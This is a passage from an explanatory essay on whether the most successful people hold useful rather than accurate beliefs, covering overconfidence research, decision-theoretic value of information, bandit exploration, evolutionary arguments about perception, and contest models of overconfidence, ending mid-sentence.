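# Do successful people hold useful beliefs instead of accurate ones? Overconfidence, success and the rationality bell curve

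## What is the bell-curve claim about success and rationality?

The bell-curve claim is an informal idea that people who reason well do better in life than people who reason badly, but only up to a point. According to the claim, the most successful people, such as the founders of giant companies, hold less accurate beliefs than the merely successful because they believe what it helps them to believe. On a graph, rationality would rise with success, peak somewhere among comfortable professionals, and fall at the top. The name refers to this hump, not to the normal distribution in statistics.

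No one person seems to have originated the idea. It circulates in conversation, business advice and discussion forums without a defining text or agreed wording, and the writers who come closest to it in print mostly assert only part of it. "Rational", "overconfident" and "successful" each have several meanings in this debate, and some of the disagreement comes from people switching between them.

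### Two meanings of rationality

Yudkowsky (2009), in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes epistemic rationality, forming beliefs in ways that make them accurate, from instrumental rationality, choosing in ways that achieve one's goals. He illustrates the epistemic kind with a bookcase. Someone who mistakenly believes there is a bookcase in the room will walk over to get a book and be disappointed. In this example, the false belief leads to a wasted trip, so a more accurate belief would also have served the person's goals better.

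A false belief can be useful. Suppose a man has to give a toast at his sister's wedding. His last few speeches went badly, which suggests this one will too. If he believes that, his voice will shake and he will rush. If he somehow believes that he is a gifted speaker, he will slow down and the guests will enjoy the toast more. The belief is false, but it gets him what he wants. An accurate belief can also be useless. Yudkowsky notes that probability theory applies equally well to estimating the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head, and few people would gain much from getting that number right.

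A person is accuracy-seeking when they form a belief by asking what the evidence shows. They are usefulness-seeking when they form it, knowingly or not, because holding it brings benefits. Psychologists use the term "positive illusion" for a flattering false belief about oneself, one's control over events or one's future. Self-deception is a narrower term for a false belief that a person keeps because they have a motive to, even though their own evidence should have corrected it.

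The bell-curve claim is about epistemic rationality. If it were about instrumental rationality, which Yudkowsky sometimes calls "winning", it would nearly contradict itself, because it would mean that the people who best achieve their goals are bad at achieving them. The contradiction isn't complete, since a person can choose badly and still win by luck. Whether people who deliberately study rationality win more often is a separate dispute.

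### Calibration and the kinds of overconfidence

Nobody can check all of a person's beliefs, so researchers usually ask a set of questions and record how sure the person is of each answer. A person is calibrated if about 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, uses questions about which of two American cities has more people, such as Denver or Phoenix. On questions like these, 200 test-takers were 75% confident on average and got 45% right. When the answer is a number, such as the length of the Nile, researchers instead ask for a range that the person is 90% sure contains it. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, cite earlier studies in which such ranges contained the true answer less than half the time.

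| Set of answers | Stated confidence | Share that proved true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 80% | 80% | Calibrated |
| Made-up example | 60% | 75% | Not confident enough |
| City populations (Dorst) | 75% on average | 45% | Too confident |
| Ranges for numerical answers (Moore and Healy) | 90% | Under 50% | Too confident |

"Overconfidence" covers more than poor calibration, and Moore and Healy complain that psychologists had been using the word for different errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes he got five out of ten quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others, like a student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain, like a group of 100 students who are each at least 90% sure they scored below five when 20 of them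 scored above five.

These errors do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores and yet think they did worse than everyone else. On easy tasks they underestimate their scores and think they did better than everyone else. Moore and Healy's explanation does not require vanity. After a test, people have only a rough feeling for how they did, and they know even less about how others did. A sensible estimate then lies between what they expected beforehand and what the feeling suggests:

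estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × signal

Here the signal is the rough feeling, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the information gets worse. Suppose everyone expected to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz turns out to be easy and scores are around 9. If w is one quarter for her own score, a test-taker guesses that she got 8. If w is one half for other people's scores, she guesses that they got 7. She underestimates her own score by a point but still wrongly believes that she scored higher than the others.

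The claim that successful people are overconfident is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of overconfidence. Moore and Healy cite several studies in which people were most likely to underestimate their performance when they were especially skilled or success was likely. A person who does this might still rank herself too high relative to others or be far too certain about next year.

Dorst raises the deeper problem that people can be wrong without being irrational. He calls people "overconfident" only if they are surer than their evidence warrants, and argues that poor calibration is imperfect evidence of that. A student with an outdated geography textbook can reason perfectly well and still get many answers wrong. Flipping a coin would have got about half of the city questions right, so a score of 45% suggests that those questions contained some misleading clues.

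One of his examples fits entrepreneurs fairly well, though he doesn't apply it to them. Someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it ten times. The rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, yet either all ten will land heads or none will. A founder's beliefs about her company are a bit like the tosses. Whether customers come, investors follow and good engineers join may all depend on one or two underlying facts, so the beliefs tend to come true together or fail together. Someone who checks them afterwards learns a lot about how the company turned out but not much about how well the founder reasoned.

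### A description, a cause and a piece of advice

The bell-curve claim combines three assertions that need different evidence. The descriptive assertion is that the most successful people hold less accurate beliefs than the moderately successful. The causal one is that seeking useful beliefs made the most successful people both successful and inaccurate. The normative one is that people who want that kind of success should do the same. The description could be right without the causal story being right, and the advice could be bad even if both are, for instance if the same habit ruins most people who adopt it.

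Sam Altman, in *How To Be Successful* (2019), comes close to asserting the whole claim. After observing thousands of founders, he writes that the most successful people he knows "believe in themselves almost to the point of delusion", and he advises readers to "cultivate this early". He argues that without self-belief, people find it hard to let themselves have contrarian ideas about the future, which is where he thinks most value gets created, and almost impossible to keep up their own morale and their team's.

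However, the essay as a whole is more cautious than those lines. Altman does not compare highly successful people with moderately successful ones, so he does not describe a bell curve. He observes that most highly successful people have been really right about the future at least once when others thought they were wrong, which is success through an accurate belief. He tells readers to trust themselves more as they collect evidence that their judgment is good. He also recommends listening to criticism and assuming it is true, because truth-seeking "is what separates self-belief from self-delusion".

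In an excerpt from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman offers a version of the descriptive part as a hypothesis. He expects the people with the most influence over others' lives to be optimistic and overconfident, and to take more risks than they realise. He thinks confidence helps them win resources and raise morale, but he also thinks success made them overconfident, because past successes confirmed their faith in their own judgment and other people's admiration reinforced it. To the extent that this is right, someone who copied their overconfidence would be copying a result of success.

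Rao, in *Charismatic Epistemologies*, describes something similar from the inside. The habits he lists include doing a lot of one's own research, being acutely sensitive to flaws in other people's thinking, and looking for hidden agendas in those who disagree before examining their arguments. He says crackpots reason this way too, "except that it is accompanied by high success". In his account, these ways of thinking begin when successful and unusual people try to explain their own lives to themselves, so here too at least some of the strange thinking comes after the success.

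Forum writers have more often argued for a weaker premise, that knowing the truth may not benefit the person who knows it. The economist Robin Hanson, in the LessWrong post *The Costs of Rationality*, warned newcomers that if knowing the truth is not reward enough, "perhaps you'd be better off not knowing". He suggested that they might prefer to be rational only on the usual practical topics, where other people respect it. Another LessWrong post, *In Defence of False Beliefs*, questions whether truth is always a net gain for the individual. Neither post makes the prediction about the most successful people that the bell-curve claim requires.

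Chamorro-Premuzic (2013), in *Confidence does not lead to success*, rejects the description outright. He says that successful people tend to be more confident only because they are usually more aware of their competence, and that their confidence does not differ much from other people's. If so, outsiders may be mistaking well-founded confidence for delusion. Opinion seems to divide partly by profession. Parker, Somerville and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and Behavioral Consequences of Confidence in Knowledge*, started from the impression that the popular press and researchers on judgment hold very different beliefs about what confidence leads to.

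### Two graphs that are easy to confuse

A researcher with a success score and an accuracy score for every adult in a country could draw two graphs. The first would show people's average accuracy at each level of success, and the descriptive part of the bell-curve claim predicts a hump in it. The second would show people's average success at each level of accuracy, so it should matter more to someone deciding how to think.

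A hump in the graph sorted by success does not imply a hump in the graph sorted by accuracy. Suppose that overconfident people take larger risks. Most of them lose and end up among the many people who are doing badly for other reasons. A few win enormously and make up much of the group at the very top. Average accuracy can then drop among the most successful, even though more accurate people do better on average at every level of accuracy. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from which cases one looks at rather than from cause and effect. Similarly, every lottery millionaire bought a ticket, even though buying tickets loses money on average.

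Kahneman made the same point in a 2018 talk. According to Business Insider India's *The 2 traits that help the most successful people stand out* (2018), he called it a "paradox" of success that optimism does not pay on average, and yet "extreme success is impossible without optimism". He was thinking of Canadian inventors whom an advisory service had told to give up. The average inventor would have been better off financially if they had taken the advice and got an ordinary job, but the most successful inventors would not have been. The apparent paradox mostly goes away once the two graphs are separated, because the questions "What are the winners like?" and "How do people like this usually do?" can have opposite answers.

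Averages may not matter to someone who wants only extreme success. That person would care about the chance of reaching the top at each level of accuracy, which could well be higher for the overconfident. But taking a long shot does not require a false belief about the odds. Altman recommends small bets that lose the stake if they fail and make a hundred times the stake if they work. If such a bet works one time in fifty, its expected value (the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability) is a gain of roughly the stake itself (0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 1 = 1.02). A founder could know that she will very probably fail and still have a good reason to try, though from outside she may look just like someone who thinks she cannot lose.

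Drawing either graph also assumes that people have a general level of accuracy to plot, but researchers disagree about whether overconfidence is a general trait. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found mixed evidence. In one of their studies, 381 baseball fans predicted game results, solved visual puzzles and guessed people's weights from photographs. Overestimation on one task barely predicted overestimation on another, with an average correlation of 0.12, and the average for overplacement was 0.10. Overprecision was much more consistent across tasks, at 0.68. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) agree that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but using the methods of individual-differences research, they find a stable "core overconfidence" that all the forms share. If Li and colleagues are closer to the truth, a founder who is extremely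 overconfident about her company may be realistic about everything else, and giving her one position on a scale of rationality would be misleading.

### What counts as success

Altman leaves the measure of success open, listing "money, status, impact on the world, or whatever". Kahneman's hypothesis concerns influence. Other possible measures include wellbeing and achievement, such as a proof or a working engine. There is little reason to expect rationality to have the same relationship with all of these, because beliefs contribute to them in different ways.

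Status and influence depend heavily on what other people think, so even a false belief can help its holder by making them more convincing. A designer's self-regard doesn't affect whether an engine runs, although it may keep the designer working for longer. Money falls in between, since an investor who misjudges a price usually loses money, while a founder raising funds may benefit from sounding certain. Beliefs affect wellbeing more directly, because thinking well of one's life is part of what many people mean by being happy. *The Tragedy of the Social Epistemology Commons*, a LessWrong post, argues that the beliefs that most help people to get love, belonging, esteem and self-respect "generally deviate from factual accuracy". It also suggests that for reasonably well-off people in the West these needs matter more than material ones, which are fairly easy to meet. If that is right, false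 beliefs might help ordinary people in their private lives at least as much as they help billionaires, and there would be no particular reason to expect a hump in the curve.

Wealth also has a much wider range than wellbeing. The largest fortunes are many thousands of times the typical one, whereas nobody scores thousands of times the average on any happiness scale that psychologists use. This leaves a lot of room at the top of the wealth range for people who took enormous risks and got lucky, so a drop in accuracy at the extreme is more plausible for wealth than for wellbeing.

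An overconfident belief could also be useful to society without being useful to the person who holds it. Kahneman called optimism the "engine of capitalism" because society gains when many people try things against the odds and a few succeed, even though most fail.

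## Why should accurate beliefs be the most useful ones?

Decision theory gives a general reason to expect accurate beliefs to be useful. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an ideal agent. An ideal agent is any decision-maker, such as a person, firm or animal, that reasons by the rules of probability and always picks the option with the highest expected value. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in the 1920s, in manuscript pages later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

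### The value of free information

Suppose the agent has to pick one of several acts, and can either pick now or run a free test first. Write V(A, e) for the expected value of act A once the test has come out as e, and Pr(e) for the agent's probability of that result. The two plans are then worth:

choose now: max over A of [ Σ Pr(e) × V(A, e) ]

test first: Σ Pr(e) × [ max over A of V(A, e) ]

An agent who tests before choosing can pick a different act for each result, whereas one who chooses now must settle on a single act. The agent who tests can still pick that same act whatever the result, so she cannot expect to do worse. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes the expected payoff of choosing now as the maximum of an average and that of testing first as an average of maxima. The first is never larger than the second, and the two are equal when the same act is best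 whatever the result.

Suppose a project costs 40 and pays 100 if it succeeds. If the chance of success is p, going ahead is worth 100p − 40 on average and staying out is worth 0, so going ahead makes sense when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.5, going ahead is worth 10. If the agent could first learn whether the project will succeed, she would go ahead only in the half of cases where it does, and gain 60 each time. Her average gain across all cases would then be 30 instead of 10, so the information is worth 20 to her.

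Imperfect information can help too. A pilot study that is right 80% of the time would move her probability to 0.8 or 0.2. She would go ahead after a good result, for an average gain of 40, and drop the project after a bad one, so the plan would be worth 20. A pilot that is right only 55% of the time would move her probability to 0.55 or 0.45. Both are above 0.4, so she would go ahead either way and the pilot would be worth nothing.

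The theorem holds only on average. Even a good pilot is sometimes misleading, and an agent who therefore drops a project that would have succeeded loses 60. The theorem also uses the agent's own probabilities, so it offers little protection to someone whose starting probabilities are bad. Overconfidence can make checking look pointless. If the true chance of success is 0.3 but the agent believes it is 0.95, she values going ahead at 55 and learning the outcome first at 57, so she would refuse to pay 5 to find out. But going ahead will lose her 10 on average, while finding out first would gain her 13 on average after the fee.

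### When an error costs nothing

The same project shows what an agent can lose by holding a false belief. In each row below, she goes ahead if she believes the chance of success is above 0.4.

| True chance | Believed chance | Choice | Average result | Best possible | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Go ahead | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Go ahead | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Stay out | 0 | 20 | 20 |

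An error harms the agent only when it changes the agent's choice. All three errors are the same size, but the second is harmless because an agent with an accurate belief would have made the same choice.

*In Defence of False Beliefs* defines the "decision value" of a belief as the total payoff of the actions a person takes while holding it, minus the payoff of the actions they would have taken with the next best alternative. If no action changes, the decision value is zero. Most people, for instance, would live almost identical lives whether they accepted general relativity, Newton's account of gravity or just the idea that heavy things fall down. The essay argues that this is the main reason people who care a lot about accuracy don't systematically win.

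That explanation seems plausible for physics but less so for beliefs about one's own prospects, because people use those beliefs in many decisions. Suppose the agent in the second row has to turn down a job worth 30 to run the project. She believes the project is worth 50, so she declines the job. The project is really worth 20, so her error, which did no harm before, now leaves her 10 worse off. It could also hurt her when she decides how much to borrow or whether to keep looking for other work.

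### When the theorem's conditions fail

Arguments for useful false beliefs mostly rely on cases that the theorem does not cover. In the simplest of these, other people react to what the agent believes. Schwarz imagines a psychologist who works out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about either, and puts a dollar in that one. If you just choose, you can expect to get the dollar. If you first read a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, you will follow the note and get 90 cents on average. Becoming informed can only hurt you here, because the psychologist put the money where you would look without evidence. In more familiar cases, overrating yourself may help if it scares off competitors or wins over investors.

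A belief, or the act of checking it, can also change the outcome. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Confidence can instead improve the outcome, as with the nervous man giving a wedding toast. Suppose the project's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.4b, where b is the founder's own estimate of that chance. The only accurate estimate is one third, and a founder who holds it will stay out and get nothing. A founder who believes 0.9 raises the true chance to 0.56 and gains 16 on average, although her estimate is still too high. Her gain depends on confidence having a large effect. If the chance were 0.2 + 0.1b, even complete certainty would raise it only to 0.3, and she would lose 10 on average. The actual size of the effect is an empirical question.

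Some beliefs are pleasant or painful in themselves. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography but can first read a plot summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so the reader sensibly refuses it. One could reply that the summary was never free information, since reading it takes away the suspense. *In Defence of False Beliefs* counts such effects separately, as the "intrinsic value" of a belief. In its example, a woman called Gina believes that a benevolent being named Galactus watches over her. She makes nearly the same decisions as her sceptical friend Lucius but enjoys life more. On this account, a false belief is worth having if the pleasure it brings outweighs the harm from worse decisions.

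Commenters on the essay objected that Gina is invented, and that beliefs that seem not to affect decisions often do. The essay's example of a belief with a lot of intrinsic value and little decision value is a teenager's belief that their crush loves them back. One commenter pointed out that the teenager will act on this belief and, if it is false, may well put the other person off.

Thinking takes time and effort, even when the data are free. If working out whether the project will succeed would cost the agent more than 20, she should go ahead without knowing. She might try to work out exactly how much thought each question deserves, but that takes thought too. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues describe this as a potential infinite regress, and infer that some inflexible part of the decision system has to stop it. The time and effort thinking takes are a good reason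 to leave many questions open and to use rules of thumb for others, but not much of a reason to prefer flattering answers, because an unflattering guess is just as quick.

Finally, the proof assumes that the agent can trust her later self to draw the right conclusion from the test and act on it. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser, who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst option. A more ordinary case is someone whose priorities change when temptation arrives. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed that such a person may do better by staying uninformed, which they called strategic ignorance.

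Suppose that smoking a cigarette gives a man 10 units of pleasure and later does him either 14 or 30 units of harm, which he thinks equally likely. When he plans ahead he counts the harm in full, but when someone offers him a cigarette he counts only half of it. While he doesn't know which figure is right, he expects 22 units of harm, counts 11, and refuses. If he learned that the figure was 14, he would count 7 and accept, which would leave him 4 units worse off when the harm is counted in full, as it is in his plan. If he learned that it was 30, he would still refuse. He therefore does better not to find out. A false belief that the harm is certainly 30 would protect him equally well.

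The theorem also depends on a particular theory of rational choice. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that the chance of success is between 0.3 and 0.6. Skyrms notes that it also fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them.

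Skyrms shows that the theorem holds however the agent's beliefs will change, as long as she regards the change as learning. Roughly, this means that if she supposes she will later be 70% confident of something, her confidence in it now, on that supposition, is also 70%. A plan to talk oneself into a belief fails this test. A founder who plans to listen to motivational speeches until she feels 90% sure of success does not think today that feeling 90% sure would mean she had a 90% chance. The theorem therefore gives her no reason to expect the speeches to improve her decisions, though they might help in one of the other ways.

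### Optimism as a way of exploring

In one setting, the bandit problem, researchers deliberately build inflated estimates into a method of choosing. An agent repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). With each pick, the agent earns something and learns about that option. The difficulty is deciding when to stop trying new options and stick with a good one.

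Suppose there are ten rounds. Option A always pays 5. Nobody has tried option B, which is equally likely to pay 8 every time or nothing every time, an expected payoff of 4 a round. A short-sighted agent, who looks only at the next payoff, picks A every time and ends up with 50. An agent who tries B once does better, with an average of 62.5. Half the time she finds that B pays 8, sticks with it and ends up with 80. The other half, she gets nothing, goes back to A and ends up with 45.

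The short-sighted agent would also try B if she wrongly thought that it paid 6. A common method of solving bandit problems has this effect. It gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = average payoff so far + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of picks so far, n is the number of times the agent has picked this option, and c scales the bonus. Options the agent has rarely picked get a large bonus, which shrinks as the agent picks them more. Computer scientists call this optimism in the face of uncertainty.

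Optimism works better than pessimism here because someone who overrates an untried option tries it and discovers the mistake, while someone who underrates it never tries it and so never finds out. Bhui and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "hot stove effect", in which an early bad experience deters people from exploring something that might have been rewarding.

In the formula, the inflated number doesn't seem to be a belief. The average is the estimate of what the option pays, and the bonus is a separate rule about what to try next. The distinction is less clear in some simpler methods, which store only one number for each option, start it too high and let experience bring it down. One way to tell whether the number is a belief is to see what else the agent does with it. Suppose she has to commit to one option for all ten rounds. An agent who believes that B pays 6 will commit to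 B and get 40 on average, when she could have had 50 with A. An agent who uses the 6 only to decide what to explore will commit to A.

An agent who looks ahead also doesn't need the false belief. Even if she correctly expects B to pay 4, she will try it once, because she knows that what she learns may be worth more than the 1 she expects to lose. Inflated estimates help the short-sighted agent because they offset her failure to look ahead. A commenter on *In Defence of False Beliefs* suggested that undue optimism might similarly offset people's pessimism and self-doubt. That may be true of some founders, but the bonus in the formula shrinks as results come in, so the bandit argument doesn't justify a founder being as certain after five years of losses as she was at the start.

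### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators make a more radical argument from natural selection. They claim that evolution favours perceptions that track what is good for the organism, and that these generally do not match reality. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues present a theorem to this effect in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. The theorem concerns perception, but if it were right, we might expect something similar for beliefs.

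In their example, an organism has to choose between two sensory signals, each of which could come from any of three foods. The foods have fitness values of 20, 4 and 3. Given how common each food is and how often it produces each signal, the probabilities work out as follows:

| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 8% | 69% | 23% | 5 |
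| Signal 2 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.6 |

An organism with the "Truth" strategy assumes each signal comes from its most probable food. It treats signal 1 as the food worth 4 and signal 2 as the food worth 3, so it picks signal 1 and gets 5 on average. An organism with the "Fitness-only" strategy compares the expected fitness of the two signals, so it picks signal 2 and gets 6.6 on average.

When the strategies can choose freely among signals, Fitness-only never does worse than Truth in expected fitness, because by definition it picks the signal with the highest expected fitness. The two do equally well only when they pick the same signal. Prakash and colleagues calculate that, across all possible fitness values and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of signals. That is one third for four signals and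 98% for a hundred. The calculation treats every pairing of the two strategies' picks as equally likely. This is questionable, since both strategies use the same probabilities and fitness values and so might pick the same signal more often than the calculation assumes.

The bigger problem is the label "Truth". Both strategies start from the same accurate probabilities, but the Truth strategy then discards most of them, treating a 60% chance as a certainty and ignoring a 20% chance of the best food. A person who did that would be badly overprecise. Someone who kept accurate probabilities and maximised expected value would be following the Fitness-only strategy. So the theorem shows that acting on a single best guess is worse than taking uncertainty into account, which Good would have accepted, but it doesn't show that false beliefs beat accurate ones.

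Hoffman's broader argument rests on related models as well as this theorem. In these models, an organism has only a few signals to represent many states of the world, and it does best by using the same signal for states with similar payoffs. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reconstructs one of these models using bananas whose colour runs from green through yellow to black. Yellow bananas are the most nutritious. With four signals, a scheme that gives green and black bananas the same signal has an average payoff of 0.67, while the best scheme that keeps the colours in order averages 0.48. An organism using the first scheme can tell which bananas are nutritious but not which of two bananas is greener.

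Martínez then shows that the result reverses when the organism has to combine two pieces of information. Some bark beetles choose trees by both smell and bark colour. In his model, the best trees have a faint smell if their bark is dark and a strong smell if it is light. The part of the beetle that detects smell has no information about bark colour, so it cannot work out how good the tree is. Signals that keep the smells in order now score 0.66, against 0.44 for the best signals tuned to payoffs. The advantage holds as long as the ideal smells for the two kinds of tree are not too similar. Signals only have to preserve an order to count as true in this model, which is a modest standard.

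Having several goals has much the same effect as having several sources of information. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) describe a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. To lay eggs, the frog doesn't need to tell very salty pools from fresh ones, since both are bad. But if the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water, a frog that can't tell them apart will go hungry. In evolutionary simulations, the difference between perception tuned to payoffs and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew. This result depends on perception staying the same when goals change, since an animal that could rebuild its senses for each task would not need accurate ones.

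Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* fits both sides into one mathematical framework. If an organism has one fixed way of representing the world and uses it for many tasks, selection preserves the distinctions that affect its payoff on at least one of those tasks, as far as its capacity allows. Distinctions that never affect the payoff can disappear. With a single task this gives Hoffman's result, and with many varied tasks it gives something close to accurate perception. This is much the same idea as decision value, applied to a range of tasks.

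A founder's belief about demand for her product is a bit like the frog's perception of salt. An inflated estimate may be good for morale, but if she also uses it for planning, she will order too much stock and hire too many people. She could avoid this by planning with a separate, accurate estimate and using the inflated one only in speeches, but then it is doubtful that she believes the inflated one.

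### What an agent with many goals has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that supports the same conclusion in a different way. They consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A table of those probabilities, or a close approximation to it, is a world model. The agent has to achieve goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. On every goal with up to n sub-goals, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The theorem shows that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out the probabilities of its world.

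The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a certain action leads to a certain result. The agent can aim for the action to produce that result at most k times in 20 attempts, or for it to do so more than k times, and its first move has to show which. If the true probability is 0.3, the result will turn up about six times. A competent agent will therefore choose "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, and the point at which it switches gives away the probability. For a true probability P, the error in the estimate is no larger than

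√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 7.5 percentage points. The error shrinks as the agent gets more reliable or can handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. These agents acted in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and each one failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

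The original proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of the world and never chooses at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions, as long as the agent does more than half as well as possible. He points out that the goals in this extension refer to the true state of the world, so an agent with poor senses can, oddly, achieve one without noticing. He also warns that the result might not hold if speed mattered, because after the first move the best way to achieve these goals is to act mostly at random.

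The theorem makes it hard to believe that someone could be very good at a wide range of long-term projects while being badly wrong about how the world works. But it doesn't rule out narrower kinds of success for such a person. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with only immediate goals can achieve them as well as possible without a world model. Someone who is brilliant at one thing, or who made a fortune from a single bet, has also not met the theorem's standard of competence.

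The argument also has a gap for rare events. For an event with a probability of 2%, the same agent's error could be as large as 2.1 percentage points, more than the probability itself. Competence across many goals therefore requires little accuracy in beliefs about unlikely outcomes, such as building a giant company.

The theorem is also about what an agent's behaviour reveals. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows these things in any deeper sense. A founder may tell everyone that her company cannot fail, and even think she believes it, but if she keeps a year's cash in reserve and insures the warehouse, she may be acting on quite an accurate model of the world.

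## Does overrating yourself pay in competition and persuasion?

Overrating yourself might help you in a competition because people who doubt their chances sometimes leave a prize to a weaker rival. It might also make you more convincing. The first claim is based mostly on a mathematical model and the second mostly on experiments.

### A contest over a prize

The best-known model comes from Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, which the journal *Nature* published in 2011. Two contestants, who could be animals, firms or armies, can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it for free. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the one with the greater true capability wins the prize. If neither does, neither gets anything. A contestant's expected payoff is

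p_W(r − c) − p_L c + p_O r

Here p_W is her chance of fighting and winning, p_L her chance of fighting and losing, and p_O her chance of taking the prize unopposed.

A contestant claims the prize only if she thinks she is stronger than her rival. In the simplest version of the model, she always misjudges her rival's capability by an amount e, and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it. She also adds an amount k to her estimate of her own capability. She is unbiased if k is zero, overconfident if it is positive and underconfident if it is negative.

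Suppose that e is 1 and a contestant is stronger than her rival by 0.5. If she is unbiased, half the time she overrates him by 1, thinks she is weaker by 0.5 and stays out. The other half, she underrates him by 1, thinks she is stronger by 1.5 and claims the prize. If she overrates herself by 1 (k is 1), she thinks she is stronger by either 0.5 or 2.5, so she always claims it.

Overrating themselves also leads contestants into fights they are certain to lose. The table below gives average payoffs for a prize of 2 and a fighting cost of 1, against a rival whose own k is 1.

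| True position | Unbiased: claims | Unbiased: payoff | Overconfident: claims | Overconfident: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger by 1.5 | Always | 1.5 | Always | 1.5 |
| Stronger by 0.5 | Half the time | 0.75 | Always | 1.5 |
| Weaker by 0.5 | Half the time | −0.5 | Half the time | −0.5 |
| Weaker by 1.5 | Never | 0 | Half the time | −0.5 |

Overconfidence gains her 0.75 when she is slightly stronger and loses her 0.5 when she is much weaker. Small differences in capability are also more common than large ones in the model, so on average overconfidence gains her more than it loses.

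Whether overconfidence does better in general depends on r/c, the value of the prize divided by the cost of fighting. Johnson and Fowler assume that contestants with higher payoffs have more offspring or more imitators, and look for populations in which no other type can spread. If r/c is above 3/2, the only such population is one where everyone overrates themselves by exactly e. If r/c is between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident contestants can last, and so can an unbiased population if errors are small enough. If r/c is below 1/3, a population of underconfident contestants is stable.

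The figure of 3/2 comes from comparing an overconfident contestant (k = e) with one who underrates herself by the same amount, when both face overconfident rivals. As long as the true difference in capability is less than 2e, the underconfident contestant claims the prize half the time when she is stronger than her rival and never when she is weaker. The overconfident contestant always claims it when she is stronger and claims it half the time when she is weaker. Her extra claims gain her r/2 − c/4 on average when she is stronger and lose her c/2 when she is weaker. Since a contestant is equally likely to be stronger or weaker, overconfidence does better if r/c is more than 3/2.

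Real errors vary in size. When Johnson and Fowler drew errors from a normal distribution instead, the threshold fell to about 0.7, so overconfidence could be an advantage even if the harm from a fight somewhat outweighed the prize. Below the threshold everyone became underconfident, and an unbiased population was stable only at the threshold itself. The threshold stayed at about 0.7 with three contestants, and fell to 0.45 when fighting did winners only a fifth as much harm as losers. Larger errors favored a larger bias. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect overconfidence to be greatest where people know least about what they are facing, such as new technologies, if the prize is large enough.

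The model gives the bell-curve claim less support than it might seem to. In the stable overconfident population, everyone has the same bias, so the bias cannot explain why some contestants do better than others. With errors of fixed size, the stronger contestant in each pair always claims the prize and gets it, so success depends entirely on true capability.

Overconfidence can also leave everyone worse off. If a prize is worth 2 and each contestant loses 1 in a fight, two unbiased contestants whose capabilities differ by 1.5 never fight and get 2 between them. Two overconfident ones fight half the time and average only 1 between them. Both would gain if they became unbiased together, but a contestant who did so alone would do worse, because she would sometimes give up prizes she could have won.

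### Biased belief or biased action?

A contestant with a k of 1 claims the prize unless her rival looks stronger by at least 1. Someone who rated herself accurately could make all the same choices by following that rule. So acting boldly can help in this model, but the false belief doesn't seem to be necessary.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, made this objection to a broader family of evolutionary arguments. Error management theory holds that when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, natural selection should favour making the less harmful one more often. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, compare this to a smoke alarm, which manufacturers make so sensitive that burnt toast sets it off, because missing a real fire would be much worse. McKay and Efferson agree with the principle but point out that it concerns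 behaviour. A smoke alarm can have a low threshold without overestimating the chance of fire.

They also work out how low the threshold should be. If missing an opportunity costs z times as much as a failed attempt, someone who reliably picks the better option should make the attempt whenever the chance of success is above

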